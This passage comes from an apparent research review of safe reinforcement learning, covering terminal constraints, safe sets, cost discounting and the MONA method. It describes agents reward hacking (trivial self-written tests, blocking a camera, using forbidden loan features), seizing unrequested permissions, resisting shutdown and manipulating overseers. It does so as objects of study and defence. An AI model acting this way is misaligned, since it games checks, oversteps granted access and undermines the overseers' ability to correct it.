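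Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest event that makes failure inevitable. For an agent trained on short episodes, this is close to a terminal constraint, because the designer penalises an episode for ending outside the kernel even though the failure itself would come after the episode. But the designer must know where the kernel's boundary is.

The reward function also affects how large the penalty must be. In a simulated satellite task with a discount factor of 0.6, any penalty above zero was enough when the agent earned reward only for reaching its target orbit. When it earned reward for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111 times the reward for a step.

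The theorem assumes that actions have predictable results and that the acceptable risk is exactly zero. If a designer permits a small risk, a fixed penalty doesn't reliably enforce a discounted cost budget, because a penalty that makes safe and unsafe actions equally attractive can leave the agent free to choose either. It is also an open question whether the theorem holds for neural networks. A network's estimates for safe and unsafe states are not independent, so a huge penalty on one side of the boundary can distort values on the other.

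### An agent that must be able to undo its work

An agent that learns by trial and error usually starts without a verified fallback. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) have the agent learn one by training two policies together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return the environment to its starting state. The researchers' main aim was to save people from having to reset a robot after every attempt.

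Before the agent takes an action proposed by the forward policy, the reset policy's value function estimates how well a reset would go afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent skips the action and the reset policy takes over. When the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the estimate is roughly the probability that the reset will succeed. Early in training the agent can only undo small changes, so it stays near its starting state, and it explores further as the reset policy improves. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, the agent triggers a hard reset, in which somebody restores the environment by hand.

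In a small gridworld with traps, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In another gridworld with two equally rewarding goals, one of which the agent could never leave, the reset policy steered it away from the irreversible goal. The larger tests used simulated robots:

- An arm that pushed a puck, and could knock it out of reach, eventually earned the same reward as a standard agent with half as many hard resets.
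- A running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as the standard agent and earned substantially more, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.
- When the arm had four attempts at each reset instead of one, it needed 2.5 times fewer hard resets, but its reward fell by up to a quarter.

These are good results for a method that needs no list of dangerous states, but they don't guarantee long-run safety, because the threshold applies to a learned estimate. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a hard reset. This is acceptable for a puck on the floor but not for a disaster that can happen only once. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach. The experiments were all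 in simulation, where a program can check exactly whether the starting state has been restored.

Reversibility is also the wrong test for many tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the agent can complete the task in at least one reversible way. A reward for reversibility failed in the Box gridworld because the agent could not restore the starting state after taking either route. In the payment service, the starting state is an outage, so an agent that had to be able to return to it would need to keep the ability to break the service again.

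An agent may also be able to undo harm without ever doing so. QUICK would pass the test if the agent could repair the fault by switching the component back on, even though the fault would cost customers money for as long as it lasted. Being able to restore the starting state is also a form of power, and EXPAND's permissions would probably increase it. The threshold limits this problem, because an agent that can already reset reliably gains nothing from becoming more reliable. But if it can't reset reliably without the permissions, the rule gives it a reason to acquire them.

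### Learning safe sets for larger systems

Computing a safe set exactly means checking a grid of states that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Two papers from 2026 use neural networks to avoid this. They differ in whether the learned part has to be correct for the system to be safe.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a small invariant set around a resting point, which they can verify by standard methods. They then train a backup policy to reach that set quickly without passing through an unsafe state. Before each action, the system simulates the backup policy from the current state to work out which actions would keep a safe return possible, and replaces the agent's chosen action with the nearest acceptable one. Nobody has to prove that the backup policy works everywhere, because the simulation checks it from each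 state the agent visits.

The test used a simulated vehicle following a path designed to leave the vehicle's lane. Each method had 10 training runs and 10,000 test episodes in total. The table shows the typical sideways distance from the path and the share of episodes with no violation.

| Method | Distance from path | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty for violations | 0.53 m | 1.8% |
| High penalty for violations | 1.11 m | 100% |
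| Hand-designed backup policy | 0.97 m | 100% |
| Learned backup policy | 0.53 m | 100% |

The high penalty produced the safety that Massiani and colleagues' theorem predicts, but not the performance. In a harder test, a simulated quadrotor with 10 state variables had to fly a loop that went above the permitted height. The learned backup policy again produced no violations, and its position error was less than half that of the hand-designed policy.

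In the same experiments, the rule did not teach the agent to act safely on its own. When Yun and colleagues removed the safety layer from the trained quadrotor, none of its episodes were safe. The agent had learned to pursue reward and rely on the layer to correct it. This may not matter while the layer is in place, but a designer should not expect the safe behavior to continue without it.

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, train a network to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe states. It estimates from which states failure is unavoidable within a fixed time, even if the agent responds as well as possible to the worst disturbances. They train it backwards from the end of that period, one time window at a time, so that each window builds on a later one that is already trained. The method scaled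 to benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. In a racing task with more than 16,000 input values, the learned safety filter worked on tracks not used in training and on a physical model car. However, the learned boundary is an approximation, so errors in the network can cause it to classify an unsafe state as safe.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof of recursive feasibility assumes that the model predicts the world accurately. Grüne calls this the nominal case, in which any mismatch is small enough to neglect. The car in the example stops with no road to spare, so brakes even slightly weaker than modelled would cause a collision. Designers can plan for the worst disturbance within some limits, as Feng and colleagues do, but they must then forbid more of what the agent could do. Yun and colleagues assume known and predictable dynamics, but no comparable model exists for an office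 or a company's software, where other people act too.

The designer also needs a fallback. A car on an empty road can stop, after which it needs no further control. A quadrotor has to keep flying, so its fallback works only while the controller is running. If the model included a person who might switch the controller off in mid-air, a plan that left the person able to do so could violate the terminal constraint, which would give the agent a reason to resist shutdown. A fallback that remains safe without the agent avoids this problem, so it is probably the better choice wherever one exists.

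Finally, the constraint covers only the failures that somebody has listed. Such lists are hard to write. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot that should avoid hitting itself, except when clapping. In the payment service, keeping extra permissions is not on the list, so the agent would choose EXPAND if those permissions sped up the repair enough for it to earn 9. A designer who thought of this could add it to the list, and the constraint would then rule out EXPAND at any reward.

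The list can also require the agent to take power. In the hazard variant, an unrelated program keeps corrupting the payment records. If corrupted records count as a failure, the rule allows only EXPAND, because no other option ends in a state from which the service stays sound. A high enough reward for CAREFUL could change the agent's choice under a cost-only score, but not under this rule. If the designer has also listed the permissions as a failure, the agent has no acceptable plan.

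When no plan satisfies the constraints, engineers often soften them. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023) do this for motorway driving in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*. Their planner's collision constraints become penalties again, so it always has a plan, but the plan may include a collision. For the payment service, it would be better to count only failures that would not have happened by default. This would allow CAREFUL, but it requires the same baseline estimate as a capped penalty.

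## Can safety costs be counted over a longer horizon than task reward?

A terminal constraint suits failures that either happen or don't, but many harms vary in degree, and a designer may only need to keep them small. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate expected cost below a limit. The reward and the cost can have different discount factors. A designer could therefore give the agent a short horizon for reward, so that it gains little from future power, and a long horizon for harm.

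### Separate accounts for reward and harm

Let $r_t$ be the reward and $c_t$ the cost at step $t$, and let $d$ be the budget. With a discount factor $\gamma_r$ for reward and $\gamma_c$ for cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_r^t\, r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c_t\Big] \le d$$

As Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, explain, researchers typically solve such problems in their Lagrangian form:

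$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost, and the agent learns to maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the cost is over budget and lowers it while the cost is under budget. The designer therefore chooses how much harm is acceptable, and training finds the $\lambda$ that enforces that limit.

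Suppose the company in the payment example sets a budget of 5 for lasting harm and counts reward only within the episode. QUICK leaves a fault that costs 4 in every later period, so its discounted cost is $4\gamma_c/(1-\gamma_c)$. At a cost discount of $\gamma_c = 0.9$, this is 36, which is over the budget and rules out QUICK. At 0.5 it is 4, so QUICK is allowed. The cost equals the budget when $\gamma_c = 5/9$.

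With QUICK excluded, the agent chooses CAREFUL, which earns 8, over EXPAND, which earns 7. The agent doesn't count the benefit of EXPAND's extra permissions because it arrives too late. A reward discount of up to one third gives the same result, because later reward then adds at most 1 to EXPAND.

With a budget of 5, no single discount factor for both task reward and safety costs can exclude QUICK and also stop EXPAND from winning, because the first requires a factor above 5/9 and the second requires one below one third. A single factor could work with a budget below 2, but a budget that small could also rule out useful work that has minor unavoidable costs.

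However, the budget limits only the expected cost, so the agent can randomize between actions. If it chooses QUICK with probability 5/36 and CAREFUL otherwise, its expected cost is exactly 5 and its expected reward is 8.28, slightly more than CAREFUL earns alone. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example in which the best permitted policy takes the harmful action half the time.

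Designers can tighten the constraint to prevent this. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) limits the probability that a run's cost exceeds the budget. If that limit were 5%, the agent could choose QUICK in at most 5% of runs. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) goes further and bounds the expected remaining cost after every possible history. The fault's remaining cost just after QUICK is 40, so a threshold of 5 in that state would rule out QUICK entirely.

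### Why the best plan depends on the clock

In a finite problem with one discount factor and no constraints, some best policy is stationary, which means that it treats the same state in the same way however much time has passed. This can change when the agent maximises a sum of rewards with different discount factors. Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz's *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994) proves that every stationary policy may then fall short of the best result by some fixed amount. A finite problem still always has a best policy that depends only on the state and the time, and that becomes stationary after some step.

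A small invented example shows why. At each step, an agent chooses between a task reward of 3, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a safety gain of 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows the value of each choice, discounted to the first step.

| Step | Task reward | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.729 |

The best plan chooses the task for the first two steps and safety from then on. It is worth 12.6, compared with 10 for always choosing safety and 6 for always choosing the task. The agent is in the same state throughout, so it can decide when to switch only by keeping track of the time step.

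In the long run, the objective with the discount factor closest to 1 decides. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, reviews the proof and gives a formula for when this must have happened. For two discount factors $\beta_1 > \beta_2$, it is the first $n$ for which

$$\varepsilon > \left(\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1}\right)^{n} \big(V_2^{\max} - V_2^{\min}\big)$$

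The left side is the smallest loss that a single wrong choice can cause under the slower discount, which is 1 here. The bracket on the right is the most that the other objective can gain or lose, which is 6. The ratio of the discount factors is 5/9, so the condition first holds at $n = 4$. Since $n$ counts from zero, the formula guarantees safety from the fifth step, two steps later than the actual switch. The switch comes later when the discount factors are closer together. With a task discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.5, it would come at the hundredth step.

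With a budget, the best policy may have to randomise before it becomes stationary. Feinberg and Shwartz prove this in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995), along with the result that randomising adds at most as many extra actions as there are constraints. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999) gives an algorithm for the problem in this section, which is to optimise one discounted total while limiting another that has a different discount factor.

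### The agent that never gets round to safety

Many controllers, including the model predictive controllers described earlier, make a new plan at every step. If such an agent treats each step as the first, it always compares 3 with 1. It takes the task reward now and plans to switch to safety two steps later, but at the next step it makes the same plan again. It never switches, so it gets the 6 that it would have rejected at the start.

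*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes a similar case, the Procrastinator's Peril. Play gives a reward of 0.5 per step with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.2, always working is worth 3, and always playing is worth 1. The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow, but it makes the same choice every day, so it always plays, which is the worst of the three options.

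Changing the numbers would not remove the conflict. Pitis considers an agent that combines several objectives, follows the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and is indifferent between two plans whenever they are equally good on every objective. Under two technical conditions, no such agent can keep to its plans if the objectives may have different discount factors and its preferences depend only on the current state.

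The remedy is to have the agent store a weight for each objective and multiply it by that objective's discount factor after each step. In the worked case, the weights after two steps are 0.25 for the task and 0.81 for safety. The agent then compares 0.75 for the task with 0.81 for safety and switches on time. This requires one extra number per objective. Carmon describes an alternative that adds the time step to the state.

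Pitis points out that an agent that keeps to its first plan is stuck with its first preferences forever. A designer may want that from a safety rule, but not if people later change their minds about what counts as harm. Pitis suggests a compromise in which new weights gradually replace old ones.

When training enforces a safety budget, a policy that ignores the clock can lose task reward instead of safety. Suppose the agent in the worked case must achieve a safety total of at least 8. The plan that switches at the third step achieves 8.1 and collects 4.5 of task reward. A policy that ignores the clock can meet the requirement only by choosing safety 80% of the time at every step, which collects 1.2. Training would raise the safety weight $\lambda$ until the agent complied. Fischer and colleagues train their driving policy with a weight that depends on the state of the traffic but not on the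 time elapsed, so a policy trained their way could lose reward like this if its two discount factors were far apart.

The agent also has to keep track of how much of its damage budget is left. Suppose the payment agent faces a new outage every period, and each time it can take a shortcut that does 4 units of immediate damage. If it plans with a fresh budget of 5 every period, it takes every shortcut, and the total damage, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per period, is 40. ProSh instead includes the remaining budget in the state. After the first shortcut, 1 unit is left. Because later damage is discounted, this remainder grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each period, and it takes 14 periods to become large enough for another shortcut.

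An agent with a running budget also doesn't need a clock, because the budget contains what it needs to know about the past. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic world with an accurate cost estimate, their method can match the best permitted policy even when cost and reward have different discount factors.

### Where the long horizon comes from

Nobody can wait for every later cost to arrive before training an agent. The agent instead learns a cost value function $V_c(s)$, an estimate of the discounted cost that will follow a state. At a time limit, a designer can bootstrap the cost without bootstrapping the reward:

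$$y_r = r \qquad\qquad y_c = c + \gamma_c V_c(s')$$

The reward target treats the time limit as a termination, while the cost target treats it as a truncation. For QUICK, an accurate estimate of the final state's future cost is 40, which gives the cost of 36. The permissions that EXPAND keeps add nothing to the reward target. The terminal value therefore includes only harm, and the budget keeps the agent from being rewarded for reducing harm more than necessary.

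Like a bootstrapped reward estimate, this one needs data from beyond the episode. Researchers obtain such data in several ways:

- *Recovery RL* (2020) trains its estimate of future violations on previously collected data before the agent starts its task. The estimate has its own discount factor.
- ProSh runs some episodes in which the main policy acts up to a certain step and a cautious backup policy then takes over. The cost estimate can learn from what follows the handover.
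- Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, push a robot towards danger at the start of a run and record what follows. If the run ends in a safe state, they assume the robot would have stayed safe.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may be false and can bias the results. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that has regained its balance. For the payment service, it would hide the fault that matters, because the service is still working when the episode ends. The company would need records that continue for weeks after similar repairs.

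Here too, the estimate depends on who is assumed to act next. Recovery RL estimates the risk under the agent's current policy, whereas ProSh estimates the lowest cost that any policy could achieve. If QUICK's fault could be repaired promptly at a cost of 1, that lowest cost would be 0.9, and a budget of 5 would allow QUICK even if nobody stayed to make the repair.

### How close to 1 should the cost discount be?

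Any discount factor below 1 on costs can make permanent harm look acceptable. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) proves that a policy with the lowest discounted cost can have an infinite true cost. Suppose a leak costs 1 per step and a repair costs 20 once. At a discount factor of 0.9, leaving the leak forever has a discounted cost of only 10, so the agent never repairs it. Repairing it has the lower discounted cost only when the discount factor is above 0.95.

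Safety costs can be counted over an unlimited future by averaging harm per step instead of discounting it. However, Feinberg and Shwartz warn in *Mixed Criteria* that a best policy may not exist if the agent combines such an average with discounted reward. In their example, collecting the task reward for one more step before turning to safety always increases the task total and never changes the long-run safety average. The agent can therefore always do better by delaying one more step, but if it delays forever, it loses the safety gain entirely. Feinberg and Shwartz think it is more natural to combine a short-term goal with a long-term one by using two discount factors, one of them close to 1.

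Moving the cost discount closer to 1 magnifies errors in the estimate, however. If the cost estimate in ProSh is never wrong by more than $\Delta$, the expected cost can exceed the starting budget by at most

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

The next table shows the effect for an error of 0.1.

| Cost discount | Approximate horizon in steps | Lasting cost of QUICK | Largest possible overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
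| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 36 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 396 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3,996 | 200 |

The harm from a permanent fault such as QUICK's grows about as fast as the possible overrun, so a long horizon need not make the fault harder to detect. But it can make a single accident harder to detect. At a discount factor of 0.99, an accident with a safety cost of 10 is well within the possible overrun of 20. The table's figures are also optimistic because they assume the error stays at 0.1, while estimates of larger totals will usually have larger errors.

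The guarantee from Tangri and Calliess weakens even faster. Their method limits how far each training update can change the policy and bounds how far the cost can then exceed the budget. The bound contains the factor $\gamma_c/(1-\gamma_c)^2$, which is 90 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 9,900 at 0.99. To compensate, the designer would have to make much smaller updates, which slows learning. These are worst-case bounds, and typical errors may be far smaller.

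A designer can also make the estimate pessimistic. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes training an estimator to overestimate the probability of failure, so that its errors are more likely to make the agent too careful than too bold.

The budget must also change with the horizon. A minor safety cost of 0.1 in every later period adds up to 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.9, and to 9.9 with a discount factor of 0.99. If the company lengthened the horizon but left the budget at 5, it would forbid an action it had previously considered harmless.

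### Horizons for the worst moment

Chen and colleagues give each state a danger signal $\ell$, which is positive when the robot is unsafe. They define a state's safety value as the highest signal that will follow it, rather than a sum of costs. The simplest learning rule for this value does not reliably converge to a single answer, so earlier methods added a discount factor. That factor must be below 1 for learning to be stable, but close to 1 for the value to be accurate.

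λ-reachability uses a separate number for each purpose. For every training target, it draws a random number of steps $n$ and takes the highest danger signal the robot encountered in those steps. With probability $\delta^n$, it also considers the estimated value of the state at the end. On average, $n$ is $1/(1-\lambda)$ (this $\lambda$ is unrelated to the price above), so setting $\lambda$ to 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps. Learning is stable whenever both $\lambda$ and $\delta$ are below 1, so a designer can lengthen the horizon without changing $\delta$.

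The experiments used a humanoid robot, in simulation and on real hardware, that had to keep its balance on flat and rough ground and avoid moving obstacles. The method identified safe states and estimated safety margins more accurately than methods that bootstrap after every step. The robot's policy was already fixed, so the learned value served as a warning system and did not make the robot more careful.

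*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) defines a separate safety discount as the probability, at each step, that an episode of random length continues. The safety value is then the probability that nothing goes wrong before the episode ends. A policy with a one in a thousand chance of failing at each step will almost certainly fail eventually, but its safety value is about 0.91 at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 0.50 at 0.999.

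Both measures suit collisions and falls, where one bad moment is enough to cause harm, but they are less suitable for lasting costs. The cost of QUICK's fault never exceeds 4 in any one period, so a limit on the worst moment would treat a fault that lasts a day the same as one that lasts for years.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

ProSh uses separate discount factors for cost and reward, as do the method by Tangri and Calliess and the 2023 driving planner by Fischer and colleagues. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that in practice the cost discount factor is often higher than the reward discount factor, because satisfying the constraint matters most. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* and *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use the same factor for both cost and reward.

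Rao and colleagues also use one discount factor, because they interpret it as the probability that the episode continues, which lets them combine reward and safety in a single value function. This makes sense if reward and harm both stop when the episode does, but not for an agent whose effects remain after its job ends.

An older reason for equal discount factors is that they make learning more stable. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) considers an agent with discounted reward and an undiscounted risk of failure. The learning algorithm can oscillate instead of settling on a policy. Using the same discount factor for both guarantees convergence, because the weighted difference between reward and risk is then an ordinary reward. But the discounted risk is never higher than the true risk, so it can understate distant failures. The paper suggests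 learning with the discounted risk while keeping a second, undiscounted estimate to check whether the policy has become too dangerous.

Adding a second horizon probably takes little extra computation. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, trained one network to estimate values under many discount factors at once. This often improved a strong game-playing agent, even when it used only one of the estimates to choose its actions.

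There is much less evidence that a longer cost horizon makes agents safer. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs per task. ProSh stayed within the cost limit throughout training on two tasks that capped the robot's speed, and after a few steps on two that required circling inside a boundary. On the other two, where the robot had to reach a goal among hazards, ProSh's average cost was near or below the limit, but some runs exceeded it. The only algorithm that was consistently safe on those two tasks earned almost no reward.

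These results compare whole algorithms, so they don't show how much the cost discount contributed. The costs also came from speeding or entering a forbidden area during the episode, not from damage left behind afterward. No one seems to have run the direct test yet, which would vary only the gap between the two discount factors.

### When the budget requires the agent to take control

A long cost horizon can also force an agent to gain power. In the hazard variant of the payment example, an unrelated program causes 3 units of damage in every later period unless the agent keeps the extra permissions. The totals below use a cost discount of 0.9.

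| Option | Reward in the episode | All lasting costs | Costs the agent causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUICK | 10 | 63 | 36 |
| CAREFUL | 8 | 27 | 0 |
| EXPAND | 7 | 0 | 0 |

If the budget of 5 applies to all lasting costs, CAREFUL exceeds it and only EXPAND is left, as under the terminal constraint. Letting the agent randomize does not help, because the best mix never uses CAREFUL. It uses EXPAND about 92% of the time and QUICK the other 8%.

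The longer horizon causes the problem. At a cost discount of 0.5, the hazard adds only 3, so the budget allows CAREFUL and excludes QUICK, which costs 7. CAREFUL is the best option at any cost discount between 5/12 and 5/8. Above 5/8, the budget forces the agent to choose EXPAND, so a designer who raised the cost discount that far to make the agent more careful would instead make it take permissions that nobody granted. As with a penalty-only score, the hazard could also be people's future decisions.

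Counting only the costs that the agent causes, as a capped penalty does, fixes this problem. The last column of the table shows these costs. CAREFUL then wins at every cost discount above 5/9, as it did without the hazard.

The budget leaves more room for underestimating the baseline, which is the dangerous error. The hazard's true cost is 27. If the designer applies the cap to the total, any estimate from 22 to 58 leads to CAREFUL, so the estimate can be 5 too low before the agent takes the permissions, compared with 1 under the capped penalty.

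Pessimistic cost estimates reduce this margin. Overestimating harm is safe only when the remaining option is to do less. If the estimate for CAREFUL is too high by more than 5 but the estimate for EXPAND is correct, the budget again allows only EXPAND.

As with the capped penalty, the agent would again choose EXPAND under the repaired budget if the permissions sped up the repair enough for EXPAND to earn 9. The company could prevent this by adding a safety cost of 1 for every later period in which the agent holds permissions it would not have had by default. At a cost discount of 0.9, these costs total 9, which exceeds the budget, so the agent would choose CAREFUL. If the budget is absolute, however, the added costs would rule out every option in the hazard variant.

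## Should the final state be judged by outcomes or by an overseer's forecast?

An overseer (a person or trusted model that supervises training) can also assign a value to the final state. The overseer could wait and reward the agent for the outcome. This catches harms nobody expected, but it also rewards any plan whose outcome looks good, including plans the overseer would have rejected. Alternatively, the overseer could look at what the agent has just done and forecast how useful it will be.

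In the paper *MONA*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose the overseer's forecast. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains the agent on one step at a time and relies on the overseer to look ahead.

### One step at a time

A step here is one action followed by a response from the environment, such as a turn of dialogue. At step $t$, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action $a$ that maximises

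$$r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{u=t+1}^{T-1} \gamma^{u-t}\, r_u\right]$$

MONA trains it to maximise

$$r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the task, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, which estimates how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer gives this estimate without seeing what follows. Each step becomes its own episode, and approval stands in for the terminal value, as the learned estimate does in bootstrapping.

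The agent can still carry out long plans. If the overseer approves of outlining a report before writing it, the agent learns to outline, even though that step earns no reward from the finished report. But the agent has no reason to learn a plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer and help only later. Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent harmful plans of this kind, which they call multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are necessary to get a high reward.

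This helps in the case where the capped penalty failed, in which the extra permissions speed up the repair enough for EXPAND to earn more than CAREFUL. Under MONA, taking the permissions and finishing the repair are separate steps, so the time saved does not add to the reward for taking the permissions. The agent learns to take them only if the overseer approves of that step.

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a step, so the protection disappears if the agent can do both in a single step, for example by running one long script. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough that the overseer can judge it and that it can't do unacceptable damage.

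### What the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has a control incentive over something if arrows lead from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is trying to maximise.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects every later state in the episode, and each of those states affects a reward that counts. The agent therefore has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. Under MONA, it has this incentive only over the state that the action directly produces and the immediate reward and approval for that step. The action still affects later states, but the rewards that depend on them don't count when the agent chooses the action.

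The agent also has an incentive to control the approval itself. If a person gives the approval, the agent gains by persuading that person that a poor action is wise. BoMAI had the same weakness, since it had an incentive to convince its operator. The proof also assumes that no arrow runs from later states to the approval. An overseer who checks what happened before giving a score adds that arrow, which restores the agent's incentive to control later states.

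The theorem also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The agent could learn a reward hack by accident if steps that each look good happen to add up to one. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than searching for such hacks, because long plans that look good but do harm are hard to find by luck.

### Writing tests and blocking a camera

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on short Python problems. The model wrote ten tests for each problem, then a program to solve it. A fixed copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's main reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length.

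Gemini already solved such problems well, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it to behave like a bad programmer. They trained ten agents with each method and gave both groups the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also used the reward for the program to reinforce the choice of tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the numbers 1 to 5, already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it submitted programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training than the ordinary agent but did better on high-quality tests that neither had seen.

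The scorer gave each trivial test full marks under both methods because the test was correct. The MONA agent had nothing to gain from making its next step easier, so the overseer never had to notice that the tests were too easy.

The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box, which kept the episode going, and then push both boxes into the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 moves, which lose the agent at most 0.5 in total. This is less than the 1 it earns for the second box, so blocking the camera increases its total reward whenever there is time to push in both boxes.

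For the approval, Farquhar and colleagues computed a policy that pushes in one box as quickly as possible and used its value function as the overseer's forecast. With this perfect forecast, an agent that optimised one step at a time did what the designers wanted. As the horizon lengthened, the agent blocked the camera from more starting positions.

Adding random noise to the forecast made the one-step agent do the right thing less consistently, and good performance then required a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon still gave strong performance without any reward hacking. An agent with no forecast at all also needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it hacked less than an agent with a very noisy forecast, so a bad forecast can be less safe than none.

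The researchers then trained a neural network with PPO instead of computing the policy exactly, and got the same contrast. They also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training removed the habit. This is useful evidence, since a method might otherwise look safe only because the agent never tried blocking the camera.

In another variant, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. In practice, a designer won't know the length of the shortest hack, so they would have to guess low.

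The researchers had put a reward hack in each of these tasks. They also built an auction game, expecting ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to collude. The agents tried colluding but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they also did under MONA, so the game did not show whether MONA prevents collusion. The experiments are good evidence that MONA removes a multi-step hack that ordinary training would find, but they provide little evidence of how often ordinary training finds one.

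### How much may the overseer see?

Approval can depend on outcomes to a greater or lesser extent. *MONA* describes six methods, listed here in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Method | Who is assumed to finish the task | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the overseer's own plan | Overseer | Overseer's prediction |
| Forecast of the action's value | Agent | Overseer's prediction |
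| Delegated forecast | Either | Prediction market or research team |
| Trial run by the overseer | Overseer | Simulator or real environment |
| Trial run by the agent | Agent | Simulator |
| Full outcome | Agent | Real environment |

An overseer who forecasts their own plan approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. This is very safe but restrictive, because the agent can't learn any plan that the overseer couldn't complete. Forecasting the action's value is less strict, since people can often judge plans they couldn't have produced. Farquhar and colleagues expect this second approach to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments.

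An overseer can delegate the forecast to better forecasters, but they may not share the overseer's aims. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice that an agent has set up a reward hack and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the hack without knowing about it.

A trial run replaces the prediction with an observed result. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a loan task in which the agent had to summarise an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. When approval didn't depend on the decision, the MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

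A frozen model, which was no longer learning, then made the decision after each summary, and the result served as approval. The agent could not coordinate with its later self, but it learned to influence the frozen model. Reward hacking returned, and the loan decisions again depended on nationality.

If the agent does a trial run in a simulator, most of the remaining protection is lost, although the agent still can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out. In the last row of the table, the overseer lets the episode play out in the real environment and calculates the approval from the final reward, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

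### Replacing the perfect forecast with a learned one

The forecast in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task, which no real overseer would have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this forecast with one learned from examples. Heath trained two simple classifiers on situations and actions sampled from episodes. One predicted the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of reward hacking. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

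| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released, so they confirm the published result but are not a new run of the experiment. The last row is new. With the best learned approval, the agent was not observed hacking, but it also rarely did the task.

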